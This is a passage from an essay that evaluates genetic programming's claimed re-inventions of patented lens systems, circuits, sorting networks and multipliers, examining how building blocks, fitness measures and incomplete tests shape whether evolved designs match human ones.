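The lens work is a useful check because it involves different physics. In *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming*, Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones evolved eyepieces for telescopes and other instruments without giving the search a starting design or fixing the number of lenses.

Optical designers describe a lens system with a table called a prescription. Each row gives a surface's curvature, the material behind it and the distance to the next surface. The group used essentially one building instruction, which adds a row to the table. As with the circuits, this required no theory of the field. A separate program traced light through the candidate.

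In the run for Albert Konig's 1940 eyepiece, the best first-generation design was a single converging lens of flint glass. It roughly focused the rays along the axis but met none of Konig's other requirements. The final system has four lenses, and Koza judges that it infringes Konig's patent.

Three of the other five eyepieces have many of the essential features of the patented designs but fall outside the claims. The last two are new designs that perform at least as well as the patents require. If a match means that the search found the inventor's main idea, four of the six eyepieces match instead of one.

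All four can reasonably be counted as matches if the question is whether search tends to rediscover human ideas, but only Konig's counts if the question is whether search reproduces human designs. The circuits are harder to count this way, but at least the balun would change from a miss to a match if we compared ideas instead of designs.

The group's record also includes a patented system outside the two sets of six. *Automated Design of a Previously Patented Aspherical Optical Lens System* (Jones, Al-Sakran and Koza, 2005) covers this system, which has aspherical lenses, whose surfaces are not parts of a sphere. Koza's one-in-six figure does not include it.

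### Why most of the designs fell outside the claims

According to Koza, the rate is low because most engineering problems have many solutions and because the fitness measure omits the inventor's unwritten considerations. An earlier experiment by his group supports the first reason. In *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine* (1999), Koza, Bennett and Stiffelman returned to the lowpass filter, using a fitness measure that rewarded candidates both for meeting the technical requirements and for lacking the key characteristics of Campbell's filter.

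The search then produced a technically equivalent filter without those characteristics. The search could therefore reach other answers, but Campbell's ladder was the easiest to reach until the experimenters penalized it. The group in effect prevented the match by adding one term to the specification, which shows how directly the specification controls whether a design matches a patent.

If the rate of matches depends on how many good solutions exist, it should vary with the parts the experimenters allow. There are fewer ways to build a lowpass filter from inductors and capacitors than to cube a voltage with transistors and resistors. The results fit this explanation, but two infringing designs are too few to test it properly.

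Koza's explanation leaves out the breadth of the claims. Campbell applied for his patent when few people had designed filters, so he could claim the general ladder arrangement. Cipriani and Takeshian worked in a crowded field and claimed a specific circuit. A search that behaved identically in both cases would infringe Campbell's broader patent far more often. The infringement rate therefore depends partly on how much the patent office let each inventor claim.

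The omitted considerations are a bigger problem because some may be real requirements, such as working in a hot car or with a weak battery. Koza and colleagues acknowledge that fitness measures in published work on circuits typically had only a few elements, rarely as many as four. The data sheet for a commercial circuit usually lists a dozen or more requirements. A "functional duplicate" is therefore a design that duplicates the functions the group measured.

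### Who judged, and what happened to the failures

The group itself decided which designs infringed, and nobody argued the other side. In a lawsuit, a court first settles what the words of the claims mean, and the two sides then argue over every element. Under the doctrine of equivalents, a court might have found that the balun or some of the three similar eyepieces infringed, even though the group counted them as misses.

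The group could present either verdict as a success. It could say that a machine had reproduced an invention if the evolved design infringed the patent, or had invented something new if it didn't. Genetic Programming Inc. made both arguments. The group therefore had little reason to push borderline cases in one direction, but for the same reason, reaching the overall total of 21 is not a demanding test.

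The choice of targets is a bigger problem. Researchers who browse patents for suitable problems will pass over inventions they can't simulate or score, such as circuits that depend on an unusual manufacturing process, and may also avoid those that look too hard. So the six circuits are not a random sample of analog patents, and the success rate on them can't be generalized to the rest.

The list also excludes failures. According to Genetic Programming Inc., a run on a patented problem can fail, produce an infringing solution, or produce a non-infringing one, and all 21 entries are of the last two kinds. Readers can calculate how often a successful design infringed, but to calculate how often the search succeeded, they would also need to know how many other patents the group tried.

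Koza and colleagues report that all 11 full runs on the six patents for newer circuits produced a satisfactory circuit. A search that depends on chance normally needs several attempts at a hard problem, so they took this result as a sign that the method was far from its limit.

The 11 straight successes are good evidence that the group didn't just pick a few lucky results from many failed runs. They don't prove perfect reliability, because a method that works four times out of five would still have about a 1 in 12 chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. The count also excludes partial runs that the group used for debugging. If one of those runs showed that candidates were exploiting a badly written fitness measure, the experimenters could fix the measure before the first full run. In that case, the 11 successes would show how well the search works with a specification that people have already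 corrected, and the count would leave out the work of correcting it.

If every attempt succeeded with a uniform setup and almost no knowledge of circuits, the specifications may have been fairly easy to meet. Koza and colleagues seem to have recognized this, because their next project was an amplifier with 16 requirements.

### Eight criteria and an annual prize

Patents are only one route to what the group calls a human-competitive result. Koza counts a machine-produced result as human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

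- A. It was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a patent today.
- B. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science at the time.
- C. It equals or beats an entry in an archive that a recognized international panel of experts maintains.
- D. It is publishable as new science, regardless of its mechanical origin.
- E. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better over time.
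- F. It equals or beats something that the field regarded as an achievement when it was first discovered.
- G. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- H. It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

Some of these criteria are much stricter than others. Criterion E requires a result that equals or beats the best current human work. A result can meet criterion F by equaling a discovery from a century ago, so rediscovering a 1917 filter can count. Under criterion H, Koza includes a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot soccer competition. A "human-competitive" result is therefore not necessarily better than a present-day expert's work.

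An infringing match easily meets criterion A because somebody has already patented the design. A functional duplicate meets it only if it is an improvement or deserves a patent itself. Genetic Programming Inc. lists all six newer circuits under A alone, so the claim for the five that don't infringe depends entirely on their being better or new.

Genetic Programming Inc. argues that almost any alternative to a patented design is an improvement from some point of view, and that evolved designs are often non-obvious because they contain features that would not occur to an engineer. But it concedes that a non-infringing design may turn out to be a circuit that engineers already know, which would not be patentable.

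The 2003 tally had 36 human-competitive results, of which 23 involved patents: the 21 earlier inventions and two new ones. By 2010, Koza had counted 76 results from many research groups, of which 31 involved patents. Only eight of the 40 additional results involved patents, and six of those were the eyepieces. The other two were a mechanical linkage that draws a straight line, which Robert Willis had patented in Britain in 1841, and a vibration absorber from 1911.

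Since 2004, the yearly Humies competition has given prizes for human-competitive results at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference, the field's main meeting. The competition adds outside judging, although entrants state which criteria they meet. Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones claimed criteria A, F and G for their eyepieces and won a silver award. Koza's list of 31 prizewinning results counts each of the six eyepieces separately.

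Every gold award in Koza's table, which covers the awards up to 2009, went to work that did not have a patented design as its target. The winners include an antenna for a NASA mission in 2004, photonic crystals (structures that control the path of light) in 2005, results on finite algebras in 2008 and automatic repair of software bugs in 2009. A design that reproduced an old patent could still win a prize, but the golds went to results that were useful or new.

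### A patent on evolved controllers

The group also sought a patent of its own. Control engineers often set up a PID controller with tuning rules, formulas that convert a few measurements of the plant into values for the controller's three terms. John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published the best-known rules in 1942. In one version, the engineer raises the proportional gain until the system oscillates steadily, notes that gain and the period of the oscillation, and then sets the working gain to 0.6 times the noted gain. The integral and derivative times are set to a half and an eighth of the period. Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund published improved rules in 1995.

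Keane, Koza and Streeter used genetic programming to search for better rules and for controllers with non-PID structures. One successful run took 28.8 days on a cluster of 1,000 processors, compared with an average of 3.4 days for the group's runs in those years. *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis Of Post-2000 Patented Analog Electrical Circuits* (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2003) reports that an evolved general-purpose controller outperformed conventional ones on a set of plants representative of industry.

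The three researchers applied for a patent in July 2002, and the USPTO granted it in January 2005 as US patent 6,847,851, naming them as the inventors. US law does not disqualify an invention because of how someone arrived at it. Genetic Programming Inc. had expected this to be the first patent on an invention created by genetic programming. Koza counts the tuning rules and the non-PID controllers as two new inventions, but this one patent covers both.

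The patent is better evidence on this question than any entry on the list of 21, because an examiner assessed the evolved designs themselves and accepted that they were new and non-obvious. For the entries on the list, the patent office had examined a human's design, and the group then argued that its own result was similar enough to deserve the same credit.

The examiner did not test whether the controllers work better than the older rules, because patent law doesn't require it. Non-obviousness is also a doubtful sign of quality in a design found by search. The group argued that its controllers had features that would never occur to an experienced control engineer, but Soltoggio's analysis of the group's earlier controller shows that an engineer may have good reasons for leaving such features out.

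## Comparisons that vary the building blocks or test every input

When an evolved design matches a patent, as Campbell's ladder did, there are two possible explanations. The problem may have so few good answers that any competent search ends at one of them, or the experimenters may have supplied building blocks that make the familiar answer much easier to reach than the others. The low match rate on the newer circuits, one in six, doesn't show which explanation is right, because those problems may have had more good answers and less helpful building blocks. Better evidence comes from experiments that change the building blocks, and from tasks small enough to test on every possible input, where any design that passes must work.

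### Native building blocks and the ladder

Koza argues that the building blocks carry little engineering knowledge in other fields, as he does for circuits. In the six fields he discusses, researchers used "native" representations, the notations engineers already use to write down their designs, such as the lens prescription and the circuit netlist. For wire antennas, a single instruction adds a straight piece of wire with a given length and angle, much as a draftsman would draw it. For quantum computing circuits, the building blocks are standard quantum gates. Koza concedes that such representations may not be the most efficient, but he takes their success in so many fields as a sign that the method doesn't depend on clever preparation.

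This answers the concern that someone hid the invention in the building blocks, but it doesn't show that the blocks are neutral. Koza says one advantage of native representations is that engineers can read the results. Human designs are likely to be short in a notation that suits human readers, and a search that starts from small designs will tend to reach short ones early.

The way the search encodes circuits also matters. A netlist can describe any circuit, but the search doesn't edit it directly. Instead, the programs grow circuits with instructions that divide a part into two, in series or in parallel, or connect distant points. Koza's review quotes Sean Luke and Lee Spector, who in 1996 described two ways of growing networks from program trees. One favors networks with many connections per junction, and the other favors networks with few. They concluded that each encoding biases the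 search differently.

Series and parallel divisions favor ladders because a ladder consists entirely of series and parallel connections. Seen from the source, Campbell's filter is an inductor in series with a capacitor, with the rest of the filter in parallel with that capacitor. The rest has the same structure, and so on to the end. If a fixture always measures the output across the last capacitor, a program can add a rung by dividing that capacitor in parallel, dividing one of the copies in series, and turning half of the result into an inductor. Repeating these steps adds the next rung.

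This nesting also suits crossover because a program tree is nested in the same way. One subtree can build everything beyond a given rung, so swapping in a subtree from another program can lengthen the ladder without changing the part already built. Cauer's elliptic filter can be built as a ladder with a capacitor in parallel with each inductor along the signal path, and creating the place for each of these capacitors takes only one parallel division.

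The bridged T, which one of the lowpass runs produced, is harder to build than a ladder. Its bridge jumps over a junction, which series and parallel divisions alone can't do. The program has to use the instruction that connects distant points and get both ends of the connection in the right place. The instructions therefore made ladders easier to reach than bridged Ts, but they didn't rule out either.

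Other encodings can have the same bias. *A novel tree-based representation for evolving analog circuits* (Shi, Minku and Yao, 2022) describes one that Jason Lohn proposed in 1999. It represents a circuit as a string of instructions, and construction always continues from the current active point. One instruction adds a component from the active point to a new point, which becomes active. Another connects a component from the active point to ground. Alternating the two, with inductors for the first and capacitors for the second, produces Campbell's ladder. Some other circuits cannot be written in this encoding.

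Shi and colleagues also tested their own tree encoding on three benchmark circuits. The search produced better circuits with fewer components than earlier methods did, and it evaluated fewer candidates. The choice of encoding therefore affects how well a search works and how large its circuits are. But the comparison covers only performance, size and speed, so it doesn't show whether a different encoding leads to a different topology.

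The initial population of the Campbell run gives a rough idea of what the building blocks produce without selection. It was in effect a random search of 640,000 programs, and the best of them contained one working capacitor. The instructions may favor ladders, but they didn't produce a complete one by chance in this sample. A proper control would score 21 million random programs, as many as the whole run. Another would repeat the run with instructions that don't favor series and parallel connections. Koza's group doesn't appear to have published either.

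### How much the experimenters supply

Koza's group preferred to ask how much knowledge people put in, and judged its work on the newer patents by yield, the output relative to that human input. Koza (2000) had called this the "A/I ratio" in *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming*, with A for the artificial method's share and I for the human intelligence.

Nobody can calculate this ratio because neither the output nor the input has a unit. In the filter run, the output was a fourteen-part circuit with all its component values. The input included the choice of inductors and capacitors, the list of 101 frequencies, and tolerances that the group had matched to a known filter. One can reasonably say the output is worth more than the input, but not how many times more. A high yield also doesn't rule out a bias toward familiar designs. Allowing series and parallel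 division requires very little knowledge of filters, yet it can make one kind of filter much easier to find.

The group did take the input seriously. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) describes their earlier work as following a "clean hands" policy. They had deliberately avoided known useful sub-circuits, and hadn't even removed candidates that drew enormous currents or had no connection to the circuit's input. They point out that a practicing engineer doesn't start each assignment from first principles.

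They therefore dropped the policy for their next amplifier project. They added instructions that insert a complete current mirror (a group of transistors that copies a current from one branch of a circuit to another) and several other standard transistor pairs. They limited resistor and capacitor values to a range of three orders of magnitude and hard-wired a standard input stage. They also adopted a suggestion from Trent McConaghy, a researcher in circuit design software. When a resistor was divided in two, the new resistors now got values that together behaved like the original, so a program could change the topology without immediately spoiling a working circuit.

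Koza and colleagues reproduce results from Thanwa Sripramong's 2001 doctoral thesis at Imperial College London to support the change. Sripramong evolved analog circuits with and without a library of ready-made pieces, including current mirrors and an output stage.

| | Without the library (one run) | With the library (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Last generation | at least 199 | 15, 17 and 18 |
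| Candidates scored | at least 2,000,000 | 80,000 to 95,000 |
| Complexity of the circuit | 42 | 10, 14 and 17 |

With the library, the search needed less than a twentieth as many candidates and produced much simpler circuits. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one run without the library, and it used a larger population. Still, a difference this large is good evidence that building blocks matter. The comparison also shows how they can produce convergence. A search that can insert a current mirror in one step will often end with one in its circuit, so its presence is weak evidence that the problem required it.

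### MOJITO and its trusted sub-circuits

McConaghy took this approach much further. In *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, McConaghy and Gielen report that industry was not using genetic programming to design topologies, despite the patent results. Engineers reuse topologies that others have already manufactured and tested, because a new one greatly increases the risk of an expensive chip that doesn't work.

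Established topologies also meet requirements that nobody writes down. A resistor on a chip may be 10 to 20 percent off its intended value because of variation between chips and production runs, but two resistors on the same chip are usually off by nearly the same amount, with a mismatch of only 1 or 2 percent. Engineers therefore prefer circuits whose behavior depends on the ratio of two components. If both resistances come out 15 percent too high, the ratio doesn't change. A search that tests circuits only at their intended values gives these designs no advantage, since a circuit that depends on one exact resistance scores just as well.

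McConaghy and Gielen say that a design "cheats" if it measures well but is useless on inspection. In one of their examples, a search used too many long, narrow transistors, so the experimenters had to limit the transistors' proportions. Adding each such limit takes time, because someone has to notice the problem, correct it and run the search again. They argue that a search over topologies has more opportunities to cheat than a search over component values, because it can reach many more designs.

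McConaghy and his colleagues built MOJITO to remove most of those opportunities. It considers only amplifiers that it can build from sub-circuits experts already trust. *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) describes the library as a grammar, a set of rules for what may go where. One rule might state that an amplifier has one or two stages, and another that a stage's load is a resistor or a current mirror. The choices multiply quickly, so five independent choices with five options each would give 3,125 amplifiers. *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues) reports results for a library of 3,528 possible topologies. An evolutionary search picks the topology and the component values together, and SPICE measures the performance.

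Every amplifier that MOJITO produces will look familiar to an engineer, so that resemblance tells us nothing about the problem. But because the library is fixed, we can count how many of the permitted topologies turn out to be good. *Massively multi-topology sizing of analog integrated circuits* does this for a problem with six competing goals and a somewhat larger library. It reports 17,438 designs that represent the best available trade-offs, meaning that no other design found was at least as good on every goal and better on one. These designs had 152 different topologies. Of the designs, 59 outperformed an expert's reference circuit, and they had 12 different topologies.

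So even within a small family of conventional amplifiers, the problem had no single best answer. The goals still ruled out most topologies. The original library already allowed 3,528, so the 152 that remained are less than 5 percent of the enlarged family. But the count depends on the number of goals, because a design can remain by being slightly better on just one of them. A customer who cared about a single goal might be left with one topology.

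MOJITO's library thus acts as part of the specification, because limiting the permitted parts imposes requirements that would be slow or difficult to simulate. It also prevents the search from inventing a new kind of sub-circuit. McConaghy (2013) describes the resulting topologies as "guaranteed trustworthy" in a patent on the method, *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*. This guarantee doesn't cover the component values.

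### A sorting network that beat the patent

All of these circuits have a continuous range of inputs, so no simulation can test every one. Sorting networks don't have this problem. A sorting network puts a fixed number of items in order using only comparators, each of which swaps the items on two lines if they are in the wrong order. The sequence of comparators doesn't depend on the data, which makes such networks easy to build in hardware. O'Connor and Nelson (1962) patented several of them in *Sorting System with N-Line Sorting Switch*.

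Testing all 5,040 possible orders is enough to check a sorting network for seven items. The zero-one principle reduces this to 2⁷ = 128 tests, because a network that correctly sorts every seven-item sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every other input correctly.

jix.one's *Proving 50-Year-Old Sorting Networks Optimal* (2021) gives a short proof, using a faulty network for four items. The network compares lines 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. Given 4, 1, 3, 2, it outputs 1, 3, 2, 4, with the 3 and the 2 in the wrong order. Now replace every number that is 3 or more with a one and every smaller number with a zero. The input becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, which is still out of order.

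A sorting network that fails on some input must also fail on some sequence of zeros and ones. When it fails, it puts a larger number ahead of a smaller one. We can pick a cutoff between those two numbers and replace every input number above it with one and the rest with zero. This replacement never reverses which of two numbers is smaller, so a comparator, which puts the smaller item on one line and the larger on the other, gives the same result whether the numbers are replaced before or after they pass through it. The same holds for the whole network, so it puts a one ahead of a zero when given the zeros and ones.

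The same example shows why the test has to be complete. The faulty network correctly sorts 14 of the 16 sequences of zeros and ones, and fails only on 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1. If an experimenter left those two out to save time, the network would get a perfect score, although it fails to sort 8 of the 24 possible orderings of four different numbers. It would also appear to beat the best human design, since it has four comparators and a correct network needs five.

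Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997), in *Rapidly Reconfigurable Field-Programmable Gate Arrays for Accelerating Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Programming*, evolved a seven-item sorting network with 16 comparators. To speed up the scoring, they used a chip that they could rewire for each candidate. O'Connor and Nelson's patent gives a general rule that would need 21 comparators for seven items. They add that one can do better "by the use of skill" and show a network with 18. Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth later found one with 16, and in 1966 they used 20 hours of computer time to prove that no smaller network exists.

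| Items | Comparators in the patent | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 18 | 16 |
| 8 | 21 | 19 |

The evolved network is therefore as small as possible, but we don't know whether the evolved filter or controller is. The network also differs from the patented seven-item design because it has two fewer comparators. It shares the patent's more general idea of building a large sorter from two-line ones, but the experimenters supplied that idea when they chose comparators as the building blocks.

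The evolved network and Floyd and Knuth's both have 16 comparators, but their arrangements may differ. There are 21 possible comparators on seven lines, and so about 1.4 × 10²¹ sequences of 16. Most of the differences between these sequences are trivial. *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2014) shows that all 21 choices for the first comparator are equivalent, because renumbering the lines turns any of them into any other. Of the 441 ways to place the first two comparators, only three are worth considering. A good design therefore appears in the search space many times in different forms, which makes it easier to find. Whether two networks count as the same depends on which differences one ignores.

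Later work on larger networks supports the idea that the problem itself can force convergence, at least in size. *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks* (Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2011) used a quite different search, which adds comparators so as to build up symmetry step by step. For every number of items up to 12, it found networks of a size that mathematicians have proved minimal, in some cases before the paper and in others after it. It tied a 1969 human design for 16 items, with 60 comparators, and set records for 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22 items. For 15 and 24 items, its networks had one and two more comparators, respectively, than the best known. When a problem has a hard minimum, any search good enough to reach it will match the best human result in number of comparators.

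### Multipliers unlike the textbook's

Digital multipliers allow a similar test, and here the evolved designs differ much more from human ones. In *The Genetic Algorithm as a Discovery Engine*, Miller, Kalganova and colleagues evolved circuits from logic gates, which combine zeros and ones. A circuit that multiplies two two-bit numbers has four input bits, so it has only 16 possible inputs. Its truth table lists the correct output for each input, and any circuit that matches the whole table is a correct multiplier.

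Each candidate was a three-by-four grid of cells. A list of numbers specified each cell's gate type and which inputs or earlier cells fed it. The search used no crossover. In each of 50,000 generations, it kept the best of four candidates and replaced the others with mutated copies of it. Of 1,000 runs, 992 produced a correct multiplier, and 139 of these multipliers used only seven gates, as few as the best conventional design.

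Equal gate counts don't mean equal designs, as one of the seven-gate circuits shows. Call the bits of the two numbers A₂A₁ and B₂B₁, and the bits of the product P₄P₃P₂P₁, with the lowest bit last. Both the textbook circuit and the evolved one compute three of the output bits in the same way:

P₁ = A₁ and B₁

P₂ = (A₂ and B₁) xor (A₁ and B₂)

P₄ = (A₂ and B₁) and (A₁ and B₂)

Here "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The difference is in P₃:

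Textbook: P₃ = (A₂ and B₂) xor P₄

Evolved: P₃ = (A₂ and B₂) and not P₁

The textbook circuit follows long multiplication and computes P₃ by adding the product of the two high bits to the carry from the previous column. The evolved circuit uses no carry for P₃. It sets P₃ to 1 when both numbers have a high bit of 1, unless both low bits are also 1. That exception covers only 3 × 3 = 9, or 1001 in binary, where P₃ has to be 0. Both formulas give the same answer for all 16 inputs, so testing every input can't distinguish them.

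Miller and colleagues also counted which small groups of gates appeared most often in the correct circuits. The most common was two "and" gates feeding an "xor", which an engineer would recognize as adding two products. The group that produces P₃ in the evolved circuit was also among the six most common, though that group doesn't occur in the conventional multiplier.

A three-bit multiplier has 64 possible inputs. The group allowed only the three types of gate that had worked well in the smaller circuit, and a run needed around three million generations to have a reasonable chance of success. Of 550 runs, 178 produced a correct multiplier. The best conventional design uses 30 two-input gates. Twenty-nine of the evolved circuits matched that number, and another 29 had fewer gates. The smallest had 27, one of which turned out to be redundant, leaving 26. Unlike the conventional circuit, the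 smallest circuit used the lowest output bit to compute higher ones, and the group could find no repeating modules.

The same group got a different result with adders. Engineers build large adders by chaining one-bit adders, each of which passes its carry to the next, an arrangement called ripple carry. The group evolved a two-bit adder without building this arrangement into the search. Five of the 20 runs succeeded, and the smallest circuit consisted of two copies of the best evolved one-bit adder, connected by ripple carry. An engineer had already found the same one-bit adder, though only recently.

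The same researchers produced the adders and multipliers, using similar gates and testing every input, but only the adders converged on the textbook structure. This is decent evidence that the result depends on the problem and that ordinary building blocks alone don't produce human designs. The comparison is imperfect because the adder runs used a different version of the search and a grid of only nine cells, which may have favored compact, repetitive circuits.

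A search can even start from the human design and arrive at a different one. In *Embedding Landscape Neutrality to Build a Bridge*, Vassilev and Miller started with the conventional three-bit multiplier and let the search change it while keeping it correct. Many changes don't affect the truth table, for example because they alter an unused gate. These changes can accumulate until another change makes a working gate unnecessary. In this way, the search reached a correct multiplier with 23 gates, 23 percent fewer than the original design. In *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000) also report a four-bit multiplier with 57 gates, about 11 percent fewer than the best conventional one.

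These circuits match the entire truth table, so none of them can have got its score by multiplying some numbers wrongly. But the human designers also wanted a method for building multipliers of any size, which the gate count doesn't measure. The conventional circuit repeats a simple module, so an engineer can extend it to 32 bits without a new search. In *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits*, Miller, Job and Vassilev (2000) hoped to extract equally general principles from a series of evolved circuits. They managed this for the adder, where the principle was already known, but Vassilev and Miller acknowledged that nobody had yet found multiplier modules that keep the advantages of the evolved designs.

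Larger blocks can at least make the search faster. *Scalability Problems of Digital Circuit Evolution* describes evolving three-bit multipliers from small sub-circuits instead of single gates. The sub-circuits came from earlier evolved designs, so useful parts don't have to be human inventions.

Faster searches don't shrink the complete test, though. Adding one bit to each of the two numbers multiplies the length of the truth table by four. A four-bit multiplier has 256 possible inputs, an eight-bit one has 65,536, and a 32-bit one has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Checking a single 32-bit candidate at a billion inputs per second would take almost 600 years. Engineers can sometimes prove a large circuit correct by other means, but a search that scores millions of candidates by running them can test only a sample of the inputs. Even a full truth table covers only the logic, not how long the gates take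 to respond, how much power they use or whether they still work when the chip is hot.

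## Gaps in the specifications of simulated circuits

Nobody can test an analog circuit as completely as a small multiplier, because the circuit's behavior depends on the temperature, the supply voltage and the circuits around it as well as on its input. Experimenters therefore have to pick a few conditions to simulate. In slides from a June 2004 talk, Koza and colleagues listed three things that their earlier work "did not consider": the many competing requirements of real design problems, performance at the extremes of the operating conditions, and layout with its parasitic effects. They also mentioned "intention-reality disparities" in that work. By then the group had moved on from patents to an amplifier of the kind that companies sell, which needed a much longer specification.

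### A wire that outscores a weak amplifier

Koza and colleagues point out that a plain wire immediately gets a very good score if an experimenter grades amplifiers by adding up three equally weighted errors: missing gain, distortion, and bias (here, an output that is off-center when there is no signal). The wire doesn't amplify, but it adds no distortion or bias, so two of the three errors are zero.

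The numbers below are illustrative. Each error is a fraction of its worst likely value, and the target gain is 40 decibels (dB), which multiplies the voltage by 100.

| Circuit | Gain error | Bias error | Distortion error | Total | Total with 10 added if gain is below 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wire, 0 dB | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| One badly placed transistor, 10 dB | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
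| Nearly finished amplifier, 38 dB | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A search would have to pass through something like the second circuit to get from the wire to a good amplifier. But the first transistor adds bias and distortion and provides little gain until other parts support it. Almost any single change to the wire worsens the score, so selection removes the changed circuits and the population fills with wires. The filter runs didn't have this problem because the first capacitor improved the score on its own.

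With equal weights, the finished amplifier still ranks first, so the measure has the correct optimum. But the search may never reach that amplifier, and an experimenter who stopped the run before then would have only a wire.

The group fixed this by heavily rewarding circuits for their first 10 dB of gain, enough to roughly triple the voltage. Even a single poorly used transistor can provide this much gain. In the last column of the table, the wire has by far the worst score, and the one-transistor circuit survives for later generations to improve.

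This takes very little knowledge of amplifiers, and Koza and colleagues argue that experimenters almost always know which requirement matters most. But someone still had to foresee that a wire would score well, or learn it from a failed run.

### Faults that earlier runs did not penalize

In the amplifier project, the group severely penalized circuits that had enormous currents or lacked a connection to the input, the output or the power supply. Its "clean hands" policy had allowed these faults. The group expected the penalties to save computing time and leave room in the population for more useful variety.

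A circuit with no connection to its input can get a passable score early in a run, much as the wire can, but any circuit that does the job will outscore it. A circuit that draws 10 amperes, however, could produce exactly the right output voltages and get the best score. If the score depends only on those voltages, running the search for more generations won't correct this fault.

The wide range of resistor and capacitor values was a similar gap. It spanned ten orders of magnitude until the group narrowed it to about three. On a chip, a resistor is often a winding strip of resistive material and a capacitor is often a pair of conducting areas, so larger values take up more space. At the same width, a resistor with a million times the resistance needs a strip a million times as long. Larger chips cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and each flaw spoils a larger share of them. SPICE simulates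 a huge resistor as easily as a small one, so the score did not include this cost.

### Sixteen requirements for one amplifier

The group modeled the new project on the LM124, a widely used commercial amplifier that Trent McConaghy had helped them choose. It has two inputs and amplifies the difference between them by 100 dB, or 100,000 times. Its circuit has 13 transistors, two resistors, one capacitor and four current sources. For the runs they reported, the group set a much lower target of 40 dB.

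The group hard-wired a differential pair, the standard input stage for such an amplifier, into every candidate. The search had to design everything between that stage's three outputs and the amplifier's single output.

The fitness measure had 16 elements, which the group sorted into four kinds.

| Purpose | Elements |
|---|---|
| Escaping the wire | First 10 dB of gain |
| Checking that the circuit behaves like an amplifier | Phase margin (two), frequency range up to 900 kHz (two), reversal of the output when the inputs are swapped |
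| Reaching a required value | Full gain (two), output swing, offset voltage, bias current, performance under different loads, supply current |
| Following the right curve | Direction cosine, gain ratio, direction cosine of the output swing |

Phase margin is the extra delay that an amplifier with feedback can tolerate before it starts to oscillate. The group's earlier amplifier run tested only steady voltages, so it could not have detected oscillation. Bias current is the small steady current that flows through the amplifier's inputs, and offset voltage is the error that remains when there is no signal.

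A single test fixture couldn't measure all this, so the group used five. The first measures gain, frequency range and phase margin. The second repeats those measurements with the inputs swapped, so comparing the two shows whether the output reverses as it should. The third and fourth have no signal and measure bias current and offset voltage. The fifth, with two signal sources and four probe points, covers most of the other elements. The group put multipliers, integrators and dividers into this fixture so that SPICE would do some of the scoring arithmetic.

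The direction cosine checks whether the output has the right shape, regardless of its size. If g is the ideal output and v the actual one, then

direction cosine = ∫ g(t) · v(t) dt / (‖g‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖g‖ is the square root of the integral of g². An amplifier with half the required gain but no distortion scores a perfect 1, and the separate gain ratio picks up the missing gain. The group added the direction cosine because, unlike a human engineer's drafts, most random circuits do nothing like amplification. But it isn't enough by itself. If the two inputs carry unrelated signals of equal strength, a wire from one of them to the output scores 1/√2, or about 0.71.

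To combine the elements, the group scaled each one, except the first 10 dB, to add the same penalty of 30,000 in the worst case they thought likely. For requirements where further improvement has no practical value, the penalty dropped to zero once the circuit met the limit. This avoids the fault that let the filter measure rank a failing circuit above a passing one. If a circuit can meet both limits, the experimenters also don't have to decide how much bandwidth to give up for a lower offset voltage.

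### Two amplifiers that each missed one limit

In the first run, circuits with at least 10 dB of gain appeared by generation 1. A core of the differential pair, one more transistor and a resistor emerged in generation 17 and lasted to the end. Later generations added parts that each corrected a shortfall. For example, in generation 104 a new current source brought the bias current below its limit, and in generation 113 a current mirror replaced a transistor and corrected the offset voltage.

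The best circuit, from generation 120, met every requirement except the limit on supply current. It drew 30 milliamperes (mA), but the penalty for exceeding the limit was small compared with the circuit's other errors.

As a simplified example, suppose the current limit is 10 mA and the penalty rises evenly from zero at the limit to 30,000 at the worst likely value. If the experimenters set that worst value at 10 amperes, a circuit that draws 30 mA gets a penalty of only about 60. If they set it at 110 mA, the same circuit gets a penalty of 6,000. The limit is the same in both cases, but the first scale barely penalizes a circuit that draws three times the limit.

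For the second run, the group chose a worst case for supply current that they considered arguably more realistic. The best circuit now met the supply-current limit, but its bias current was 112 nanoamperes (nA), above the limit of 80 nA.

So neither run met the full specification, even at the lower gain. All 11 full runs on the newer patents had succeeded, but their specifications were shorter. Two runs from an unfinished project are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that the earlier success rate had a lot to do with how little the group specified.

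I wouldn't call either failure specification gaming. Both limits were written down, and the results showed which one the circuit had broken. In specification gaming, the results look fine until someone runs a test that the experimenters left out.

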